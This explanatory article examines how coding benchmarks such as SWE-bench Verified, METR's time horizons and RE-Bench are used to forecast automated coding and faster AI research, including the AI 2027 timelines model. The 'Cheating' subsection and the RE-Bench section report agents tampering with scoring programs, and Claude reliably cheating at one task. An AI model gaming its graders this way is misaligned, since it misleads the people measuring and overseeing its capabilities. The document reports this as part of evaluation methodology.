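# Coding benchmarks as leading indicators of faster AI research

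## What are coding benchmarks being asked to predict?

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with an automatic check on each answer. AI developers use benchmarks to compare models. Forecasters also extend the trend in benchmark performance to estimate when AI systems will take over the programming inside AI companies and, from that, when AI research itself will speed up. The date matters because if AI systems can do the work of improving AI systems, each generation of models could help build the next one sooner, creating a feedback loop.

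In that second use, a benchmark serves as a leading indicator, a measure that moves before the outcome does, as building permits move before home construction. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) classes capability tests as leading indicators of whether AI systems could take over AI research and development. A forecaster also needs predictive validity, which is how well a test's scores forecast the real outcome, and a test can move early but have very little of it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of a reading comprehension benchmark on which language models had overtaken people by 2018, when the models were still useless for most tasks.

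### From a bug report to a score

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from real changes to open-source software. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, users report faults in a program by filing issues. Someone then proposes a code change, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. Jimenez and colleagues gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests and made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

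One of the tasks comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. A user reported that a function called `kernS` crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and pasted in the error message. The AI system receives this report and the whole repository (the project's files) as it stood before the repair, then edits the files and submits its change. Repositories in the set average 438,000 lines of code in about 3,000 files, while the average human repair touches 33 lines, so a good part of the difficulty is finding the right place to edit.

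The model is not shown the tests that decide the result. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two groups of them. Some failed before the human repair and passed after it; in the SymPy task, one such test checks that `kernS` returns the right expression. The others passed both before and after the repair, and they catch changes that fix the bug but break something else. A task counts as solved only if the model's change passes every test, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, scored 1.96%.

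A score can be too low because the tests reject reasonable solutions. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, a user had noticed that a function ignored one of its settings and asked whether he was missing something. The hidden test accepted only a change that raised a deprecation warning with the exact wording the developers had chosen in a discussion the AI system could not read. OpenAI had 93 programmers screen 1,699 of the tasks for such faults, discarded 68.3% of them, and published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. Its model GPT-4o scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on the new one. Some of the rise came from the new set's larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

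Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that lets a model search, edit and run files. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that Claude 3.7's score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold. A SWE-bench Verified score therefore describes the combination of a model, its scaffold and a particular set of tests.

### From a score to a better model

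A forecaster who predicts faster AI progress from coding benchmark scores has to assume that higher scores mean code that real projects can use, that usable code lets each researcher produce more, that higher output per researcher makes research go faster, and that faster research yields better models. Each step can fail, for largely unrelated reasons.

A high score on SWE-bench Verified is some evidence that a model can write usable code, but the benchmark's tasks differ from work on a company's private codebase or a colleague's half-formed request. About 90% of the tasks are repairs that an experienced engineer could make in under an hour, according to Brand and Denain, and nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django. The issues are clearly written because the screening removed the vague ones. The code is public and old enough that models have very probably trained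 on it, perhaps even on the issues in the test. A change can also pass the supplied tests but introduce a fault they do not cover.

Even when an AI agent writes good code, a person still has to specify the job, check the result and fit it into everything else, and the time this takes reduces the gain. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, and one of them gave an example of the problem. If a researcher asks an agent to try out a method from a paper and the agent returns code that does not run, either the method has failed or the agent has made a mistake. A researcher who cannot tell which has saved little time. Chan and colleagues say that it is unclear how directly benchmark results translate into productivity, given frictions of this kind.

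More output per researcher may do little for the pace of research, because experiments need computing power as well as code. A team that writes its experiments twice as fast still has to wait for the same chips. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast of AI progress, further gains in coding eventually speed up research less and less as computing power for experiments runs short. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan worries more broadly about science as a whole, which has by most measures slowed down even as individual scientists have become more productive. He thinks AI could make this worse if everybody consults the same few models and ends up with similar ideas, though he suspects it is too early to tell whether this will hurt AI companies.

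Faster research may not improve models at the same rate. Ideas may get harder to find, so that each improvement takes more research than the one before. AI Futures Project's previous forecast implicitly assumed that gains in software efficiency never become harder to achieve, and correcting that mistake moved its dates later. Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power, which faster research does not supply.

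### Uplift and research speed-up

Uplift is how many times more a person or team produces with AI than without it. It depends heavily on what one measures, which often causes confusion in discussions of this chain. If a job takes two hours by hand and one hour with AI, the uplift on that task is 2. If such jobs fill half of a researcher's week, she finishes the week's work in three quarters of the time, and her own uplift is about 1.3. Research speed-up, a different quantity, is how many times faster AI capabilities advance because researchers use AI.

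In *Timelines Forecast*, which accompanied the widely read *AI 2027* scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) illustrate how much a gain in researcher productivity can differ from the resulting gain in AI progress. They imagine AI agents that make many researchers 50% more productive, and suggest that, given limited computing power, this might make algorithmic progress (progress from better methods rather than bigger computers) 15% faster. They also assume that algorithmic progress made up about half of all AI progress in 2024, which means AI progress overall would be less than 10% faster. These figures are guesses, and the exact values aren't reliable. But a forecaster could be right about the 50% and still be badly wrong about the pace of AI if he assumed it would increase by the same amount.

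### The milestones

Forecasts commonly try to date one of two events. One is the arrival of the superhuman coder, which Lifland and Jurkovic define as an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. Using 5% of its computing budget, the company must be able to run thirty copies of the system for every human research engineer it has, and each copy must finish coding tasks, on average, in a thirtieth of the time the best engineer needs. These tasks include implementing experiments but not thinking them up or deciding which to run, although Lifland and Jurkovic expect the first superhuman coder to be at least as good at that as the median researcher at a leading company.

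AI Futures Project later switched to the automated coder milestone, which has weaker speed and cost requirements. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The 2025 model's more technical version requires AI systems, working alone on 5% of the company's computing power, to get as much coding done as the human coders would without AI. Both versions compare what AI can do alone with what engineers can do without it. A company could pass the milestone and still keep its engineers, because the two together might do better than either alone.

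Neither milestone means that AI does the research. The 2025 model calls the remaining skill research taste, which is the ability to set directions, choose experiments and learn from them, and it separately estimates how quickly AI acquires it. A date for an automated coder is therefore an intermediate result, and it should not be compared directly with a date for a superhuman coder, which is a different milestone.

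### What AI researchers do

The table below shows how much of the work of AI research a coding benchmark tests. It follows Chan and colleagues' description of that work, but separates writing code from designing experiments. The last column uses SWE-bench as the standard case.

| Activity | What it involves | Do coding benchmarks sample it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Coming up with ideas and deciding which ones deserve time and computing power | No |
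| Designing experiments | Deciding what to compare, and collecting or generating the data | Hardly: the task arrives already defined |
| Writing code | Implementing the experiment and debugging it | Yes, mainly through small and well-described changes |
| Launching and watching runs | Spreading the work over many machines, noticing failures and stepping in | Hardly |
| Interpreting results | Working out what happened and what to try next | No |

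RE-Bench, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, consists of engineering tasks, such as writing scripts to train a model, that people have worked on for up to eight hours at a time. It is much closer to an AI company's work than a repair to SymPy is. But Lifland and Jurkovic point out that the tasks generally require little background knowledge and no familiarity with a large codebase, and that each has an objective scoring function.

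The list also gets much longer on closer inspection. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, which also published Owen's interviews, divides AI research into six categories and more than sixty tasks, including restoring a training run that has gone wrong and keeping large clusters of machines working. It borrows its method from O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks.

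However, counting activities understates the importance of coding. The researchers Owen interviewed described forming hypotheses as vital but quick, and engineering as equally important and far more time-consuming, even for senior people. All eight expected engineering to be the main driver of automation over the following five years. Owen also showed them sample test tasks, such as replacing one component of a model and measuring the effect. Six of the eight thought that an AI able to do these alone would automate a substantial part of their hours. One estimated that it would automate 60% of their time, and another said it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". The group was small and the interviews date from 2024, but they suggest that coding benchmarks sample a large share of the hours in AI research and a much smaller share of the decisions.

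### Why forecasters use coding data anyway

Coding benchmarks are used to predict faster AI research mostly because they are available. Jimenez and colleagues could turn GitHub's records into thousands of tasks with little human effort, and their method works on any Python project. Unit tests then mark the answers, so experts don't have to read a new model's code to score it. There is no comparable supply of research questions with known answers, and no quick test for whether a line of research was worth pursuing. Coding is also close to what AI companies do and sell. Chan and colleagues cite Alphabet's figure that AI generates half of the new code at Google.

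AI Futures Project acknowledges that extrapolating METR's time horizon is a second-best choice. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The project calls the underlying tests the best benchmark available for the purpose, but Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, writes that he would much rather extrapolate a trend in measured coding uplift. That wasn't possible because nobody had run a good study every six months for the past few years. Epoch AI calls the danger of relying on what is easy to measure "streetlighting", after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there.

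Forecasters disagree most about how to allow for the work that the tests leave out. Some hold a constant-lag view, in which real-world usefulness follows benchmark performance after a fixed delay. This let Lifland and Jurkovic estimate how many months of progress each missing skill would take (Lifland's median was six months for working from a vague description without ready-made tests). Under the persistent-gap view, benchmark progress does not reach some parts of real work, so the shortfall stays or widens. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this has already happened at OpenAI.

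## How is an AI system's time horizon measured, and how far can the trend be trusted?

The best-known trend in this debate comes from METR's chart of time horizons, which shows the length of task that each model completes about half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure measures how difficult the tasks are, and that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. Many people mistake the time horizon for the length of time an AI system can work on its own.

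*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time-horizon measure because new models reach close to full marks on individual benchmarks more and more quickly, and their scores then no longer separate them. A benchmark hard enough for Claude 3.7 is useless for GPT-2, which would score zero. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts both models on a single scale.

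### From timed tasks to a curve

METR needs tasks of very different lengths. The original collection had 170, and a program scores every answer. Of these tasks, 66 are single steps in a programmer's work that take between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names. Another 97 come from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. The remaining seven are RE-Bench's eight-hour machine learning problems. Kwa and colleagues' examples include fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) and writing a script that converts data between two formats, where the programmer has to infer the rules from sample files (56 minutes).

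METR then pays people to do the tasks and times them. These baseliners work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. For the original paper they made just over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that gives less weight to very slow attempts. METR leaves out the failed attempts. Of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, only 286 succeeded. For 21 tasks METR had no human times and used its researchers' estimates.

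Next, each AI model attempts every task about eight times inside a scaffold. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets a pass mark at human level. On RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the passes and failures. This is an S-shaped curve that starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones:

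P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates *h* and *β* separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The fit gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that forty variations on one problem don't determine the result.

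### Reading the curve for GPT-5

In *tdko's Shortform*, the LessWrong user tdo (2025) cites METR's report that OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These two figures determine the whole curve. The formula gives 80% when the expression inside σ equals the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. Since 137 minutes is about 2.45 doublings of 25 minutes, *β* is 1.39 divided by 2.45, or roughly 0.57. GPT-5's predicted success rate is then 66% on one-hour tasks and 26% on eight-hour tasks.

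A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length is an average, and a model's success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR found that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone deciding whether to give the model a particular job can't tell from its time horizon which group the job falls into.

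Across models, Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, although both grew at almost the same rate. The two horizons are not fully independent, since they come from the same two-parameter curve. The formula also implies a 99% horizon of about half a minute for GPT-5, but that figure is too unreliable to use. In a note for METR on the paper's limitations, one of its main authors writes that horizons at such high reliability cannot be fitted with the present tasks. Fitting them would require around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99%, and the estimated horizon would be zero for every model.

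### The series and its doubling times

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the collection to 228 tasks. The table lists Time Horizon 1.1 values for models up to Claude Opus 4.5 and METR's later estimates for the last two models.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
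| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
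| Claude Mythos Preview | on the chart since May 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR added 73 tasks to its test suite, removed 15 and revised 53. With the new suite, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 35%, although the models themselves had not changed. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models make progress look faster.

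METR calculates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the model's release date. The result depends a great deal on the earliest release date included in the fit.

| Doubling time | 95% confidence interval | Models' release dates | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 166 to 240 days | 2019 to early 2025 | Original 170 |
| 196 days | none given | 2019 to late 2025 | Expanded 228, with the old results for models before 2023 |
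| 131 days | 107 to 161 days | 2023 to late 2025 | Expanded 228 |
| 89 days | none given | 2024 to late 2025 | Expanded 228 |

People usually round the first two to "about seven months". The figure of about four months that now circulates is close to METR's 131 days. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, attributes the four months to the original chart, but that chart showed seven.

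The 89-day doubling time has the weakest support. It covers less than two years, and METR's older tasks give 109 days for models since 2024. Kwa and colleagues said they had little confidence in their own trend for 2024 and early 2025 because it included only seven frontier models. Still, growth since 2023 looks faster than the long-run average on both sets of tasks (165 days on the older set), so the new tasks can't explain all of the acceleration.

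### Extrapolating to a month

Kwa and colleagues chose to extrapolate to a horizon of one month of work, or 167 working hours, because new employees start to become useful after about a month. An AI system with this horizon might also be able to pick up the background to a job.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. Reaching 167 hours from there would take log₂(167/12), or about 3.8, doublings. That would happen in February 2028 (745 days later) if the horizon doubles every 196 days, or in January 2027 (338 days later) if it doubles every 89 days.

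The choice of starting point moves the date by two years, compared with 13 months for the choice between the two doubling times. With the 196-day doubling time, starting from the bottom of Opus 4.6's confidence interval (5.3 hours) gives October 2028, and starting from the top (66 hours) gives October 2026. Fitting a line through many models reduces the problem, because an error in one model's time horizon has less effect on the result. Kwa and colleagues did this in 2025 and got a central estimate of mid-2029 from the long-run trend. All these dates are for succeeding half the time at tasks like METR's, and forecasters need several more assumptions to estimate when there will be an automated coder.

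### Why the latest horizons are so uncertain

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, including many that the model fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less. The expanded collection has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had people time only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the collection, which left little evidence for an upper limit on the model's ability.

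This is why the interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein, a METR researcher, wrote in a comment Lee quotes, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who also works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally either. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026 and posted a notice there the same day that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

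Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that METR could also be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, if its estimates of how long people take to do long tasks are systematically too high or too low. Such an error would distort a trend more when it is measured over a short period. As a rough calculation, suppose people do the long tasks in half the time METR estimates, which would make Opus 4.5's horizon one doubling too high. The horizon has doubled about 13 times since GPT-2, which could manage two-second tasks in 2019, so removing one doubling makes the average doubling time about 8% longer. It has doubled only six times since GPT-4o, which could manage five-minute tasks in May 2024, so removing one makes the average 20% longer.

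In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps the fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. If the penalty is too strong, it flattens the curve too much, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks for a model that passes most of them. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. That is small compared with the confidence intervals, but it shows that the longest estimated horizons depend on how METR fits the curve as well as on how the models performed.

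#### Cheating

An agent can get a passing score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the scoring program. METR looks for such runs with automatic searches and human reviewers, and rescores them where necessary. How it rescores them can make a large difference to the measured time horizon.

Suppose an agent attempts a long task six times, solving it honestly twice, cheating twice and failing twice. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if it counts as success, and 50% if METR discards the two runs. None of these choices is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may understate the agent's ability, since it might have been able to do the work properly, while counting it as success gives the agent credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the runs assumes the agent would have done as well on them as on the others, but agents may well cheat most on the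 tasks they find hardest. Because there are so few long tasks, a few such decisions can change the measured horizon substantially.

#### Does human time measure difficulty for AI?

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in 2025 to the idea of rating a problem by how long people need for it, and to METR's use of such times to measure how capable an AI system is. He praised the care that had gone into the problems. The dataset lists one of them, writing code to match payments across time zones and currencies, at 23 hours 37 minutes of expert time.

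On METR's tasks, the time a task takes humans predicts whether AI systems fail it. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in average success rates. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems using item-response theory. This method from educational testing uses records of who got which questions right to estimate each question's difficulty and each candidate's ability together. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the shape of the relationship from the data.

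They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rises. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

Frontier models crossed this flat stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so the doubling times measured since 2023 and 2024 probably exaggerate how much the models improved in those years. But the horizon kept growing fast above the flat stretch, doubling about every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (one hour) and Claude Opus 4.5 (more than five hours). Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth is exponential.

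### Whose hours?

METR's baseliners start each task without the context that an engineer gains from years of working on the same code. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on a small set of real issues from METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix them than the code's maintainers did. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would.

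Engineers at AI companies resemble the maintainers because they know their own code. If the same ratio held for long tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon would equal between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of an insider's time. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the sample was small and the ratio may well be lower for longer projects, which give a newcomer time to catch up.

Dividing every horizon by the same factor would not change the doubling time, but the trend would reach any given length later. A factor of 5 to 18 equals 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. This would delay a one-month horizon by 15 to 27 months with a doubling time of 196 days, or by 7 to 12 months with a doubling time of 89 days.

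The choice of human baseline can also change the doubling time if it affects short and long tasks differently. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. This is probably because SWE-bench Verified's times are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code. On the easiest tasks, these estimates are especially far below the time contractors need, which makes weaker models' horizons too short and later growth look too fast.

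### Witkin's critique

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He objects to METR's choice of tasks and of the people it timed.

Witkin's criticism of the tasks relies mostly on limitations that METR itself admits. A program has to be able to score every answer, which rules out much of the work that calls for judgement. The agents don't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, they rarely have to economise on a limited resource, and mistakes have severe consequences in few tasks. Kwa and colleagues also rated the tasks of a minute or longer for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder, and Witkin notes that no model scored above 30% on the messiest half. He thinks this should have been the headline result, because those tasks are the most like real engineering.

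The 30% describes models released by early 2025, so it is a poor guide to what current ones can do. It also measures the level of performance, not how fast it improves, and Kwa and colleagues found that models improved at similar rates on messy and clean tasks. But even METR's messiest tasks are scored automatically, and Witkin's objection is strongest on this point. If AI companies train their models on work that a program can score, the models could improve faster on METR's tasks than on other work, and the doubling time itself would then be misleading. METR's note on limitations concedes much of this. It says that anything a program can grade can become a training environment, and that to avoid overestimating real-world performance at all, a benchmark would have to be more realistic than the companies' own environments, which is hard.

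Witkin also complains that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. The sample is small, as the 286 successful attempts average between three and four for each HCAST and RE-Bench task that people tried. The baseliners weren't typical programmers, since most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But the direction of the bias is hard to determine. Using highly skilled people and leaving out failed attempts both make tasks look shorter, while using people who don't know the code makes them look longer. Top engineers at AI companies would be faster still, according to the METR author. The choice of average also matters, since an ordinary mean would raise the times by about 25%.

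These problems affect the individual horizons much more than the long-run trend. Kwa and colleagues multiplied the task times by random errors as large as those in their data, and the extrapolated date hardly changed. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so timing errors of two or three times have little effect on the slope over six years. Errors are also largely shared between models. If METR happened to pick easy tasks, for example, all the horizons would be too long. The METR author still defends the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the extrapolation to a one-month horizon around 2030, but not the precise value for any model. He says he has no idea whether Opus 4.5's "true" horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

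He also warns against reading the horizon as a measure of automation. A four-hour horizon doesn't mean that a company can automate every task that takes under four hours, since some are worth automating only if the AI succeeds 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon also doesn't halve the remaining human work, because even if the AI needs help half as often, its failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. The horizons apply only to software and research tasks of this kind. Horizons in mathematics are similar, but those for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter.

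### The November 2026 update

In November 2026, METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports on evaluations chosen for their relevance to faster AI research. According to Newsroom America, the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The new tasks allow longer time horizons to be measured, but their human times are again estimates, so the doubts about the old long tasks also apply to them.

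The models did worse where the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, which is part of METR's job, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results come from a few tasks, and the scores for the evaluation designs depend on the opinions of one organisation's staff. But they address Witkin's complaint that every task has to be one that a program can mark.

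METR is also testing a method that needs no human task times. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight working hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on a single task. Because every participant had an AI model, it measures the gain from a better model rather than the gain over working without one.

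## How do forecasters get from benchmark trends to a date for automated coding?

Forecasters can extend METR's trend to estimate when AI systems will complete tasks that take people a month or a year. To get a date for automated coding, they must also judge how long the tasks must be before AI systems can replace a company's programmers, whether the trend will speed up, and how much of real engineering METR's tasks leave out. In the best-known forecast of this kind, published with *AI 2027* in April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods to estimate when a leading AI company would have a superhuman coder.

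### Extending the time horizon

The simpler method extends METR's trend until it reaches the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland and Jurkovic started in March 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success. They assumed the horizon would double every 4.5 months, a compromise between the seven months of METR's long-run trend and the 3.5 months METR had measured since 2024.

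The required horizon was much harder to choose. Lifland thought an AI system could probably automate large coding projects if it could fairly reliably finish work that takes top engineers six months. To allow for METR's tidier tasks and slower baseliners, he raised the requirement to ten years on METR's scale, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic chose a month and a half. He pointed out that METR's human baseliners had a time horizon of only about 90 minutes, so AI systems might outperform people at many coding tasks long before reaching a ten-year horizon.

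Lifland and Jurkovic then added four months for making the system 30 times faster and cheaper than the best engineers. They subtracted 1.2 months because AI companies may have better models than the ones they have released.

### A worked example

These inputs are enough to calculate a date by hand, if the doubling time stays constant and AI does not speed up its own development. A work year has 2,000 hours, so Lifland's ten years is 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes. Growing by that factor takes about 16.3 doublings (log₂ 80,000). At 4.5 months each, they take 73 months, and the two adjustments bring the total to 76 months. Counting from March 2025, the superhuman coder arrives in July 2031.

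The table changes one input at a time. It uses the ends of Lifland's 80% intervals for the required horizon, the doubling time and the two adjustments. He gave no interval for the starting horizon, so the table halves and doubles it.

| Input | Values tried | Resulting dates |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 30 minutes; 7.5 minutes | March 2031; December 2031 |
| Required horizon | 1 month; 1,200 years | December 2028; February 2034 |
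| Doubling time | 2.5 months; 9 months | November 2028; August 2037 |
| Allowance for cost and speed | 0.5 months; 30 months | April 2031; September 2033 |
| Lead of internal models | 6 months; 0.25 months | February 2031; August 2031 |
| Growth pattern | each doubling 10% shorter than the last; 10% longer | July 2028; May 2039 |

The date depends most on the growth pattern and the doubling time, and very little on the starting horizon, which is the only input METR measures directly. Forecasters disagree widely about the required horizon, but this has a limited effect because doubling the requirement adds only one more doubling to the forecast. Jurkovic's requirement of about 250 hours is one-eightieth of Lifland's, yet it makes the date only 28 months earlier, in March 2029.

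Both forecasters' simulations gave a median of 2027, much earlier than these hand calculations. One reason is that they put a 40% to 45% probability on faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The other is that they assumed a feedback loop in which AI systems increasingly speed up algorithmic progress on the way to the milestone, until a superhuman coder makes it 5.5 times faster (Jurkovic's median) or 8.5 times faster (Lifland's).

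AI Futures Project later reported that, with Lifland's median inputs, the full model gave September 2028 for exponential growth and January 2027 for faster-than-exponential growth. The hand calculation gives July 2031 and July 2028, which are 34 and 18 months later. The feedback loop, the assumption that AI will speed up AI research, seems to account for most of the difference in both cases. People sometimes cite the forecast as evidence that coding automation will soon accelerate research, but much of that acceleration was an input to the model.

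### Starting from RE-Bench

Lifland gave more weight to the other method, benchmarks and gaps, because it estimates the missing parts of real work separately instead of including them in the required horizon. The method begins with RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning engineering tasks. The median score was 0.12 for people given two hours and 0.66 for people given eight hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the best. Lifland and Jurkovic left out two of the seven tasks, one because models could too easily succeed by luck and the other because Claude reliably cheated at it.

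The forecasters treated a score of 1.5 as saturation. They thought the best engineer would average about that, and that it would beat roughly 95% of the human attempts. To estimate when AI would reach that score, they fitted a logistic curve to the highest scores so far. The data did not show where the curve would level off, so they assumed a ceiling of around 2.0. With that ceiling, the curve reaches 1.5 sometime in 2026.

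The simulation used the forecasters' own estimates of the saturation date instead of this curve. Lifland and the participants from the forecasting company FutureSearch entered an 80% interval of September 2025 to January 2031, while Jurkovic entered August 2025 to November 2026. The benchmark trend therefore influenced the result much less than the method's name suggests.

An AI system that saturates RE-Bench would still be some way from doing an engineer's job. Lifland and Jurkovic divided the remaining distance into seven gaps, each ending in a milestone harder than the one before. The table gives the forecasters' median estimates in months of AI progress at the 2024 pace, with 80% intervals in brackets.

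| Gap | What the AI system must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish month-long projects 80% of the time, with clear instructions and tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Engineering complexity | Do so in files totalling more than 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
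| Parallel projects | Handle several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialisation | Do the exact projects AI companies pursue | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 copies per human engineer, each 30 times faster | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Other gaps | Anything the forecasters overlooked | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
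| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Adding Lifland's 42.5 months to the middle of 2026 gives January 2030. His simulation, which included the feedback loop and his wide interval for saturation, gave a median of December 2028.

Lifland and Jurkovic had data on how fast time horizons grow and how fast AI gets cheaper, but they estimated the other gaps much less rigorously. For feedback loops, for example, Lifland guessed that an AI system would lose 1 to 18 months of progress if it could no longer make several attempts and keep the best-scoring one. He also guessed that this loss covered 5% to 50% of the distance to work that is very hard to check, and that the earlier milestones would already have covered 50% to 90% of that distance. He used OpenAI's o3-mini to combine these guesses into a range of 0.8 to 45 months.

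Jurkovic found in METR's data that the best performance on messy tasks lagged the best performance on clean ones by about seven months for tasks longer than an hour, and by 15 months for shorter tasks. FutureSearch, whose estimate was three times Lifland's, noted that AI agents had used RE-Bench's scoring function 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. Agents that rely so heavily on seeing their score may do badly on tasks that don't provide one.

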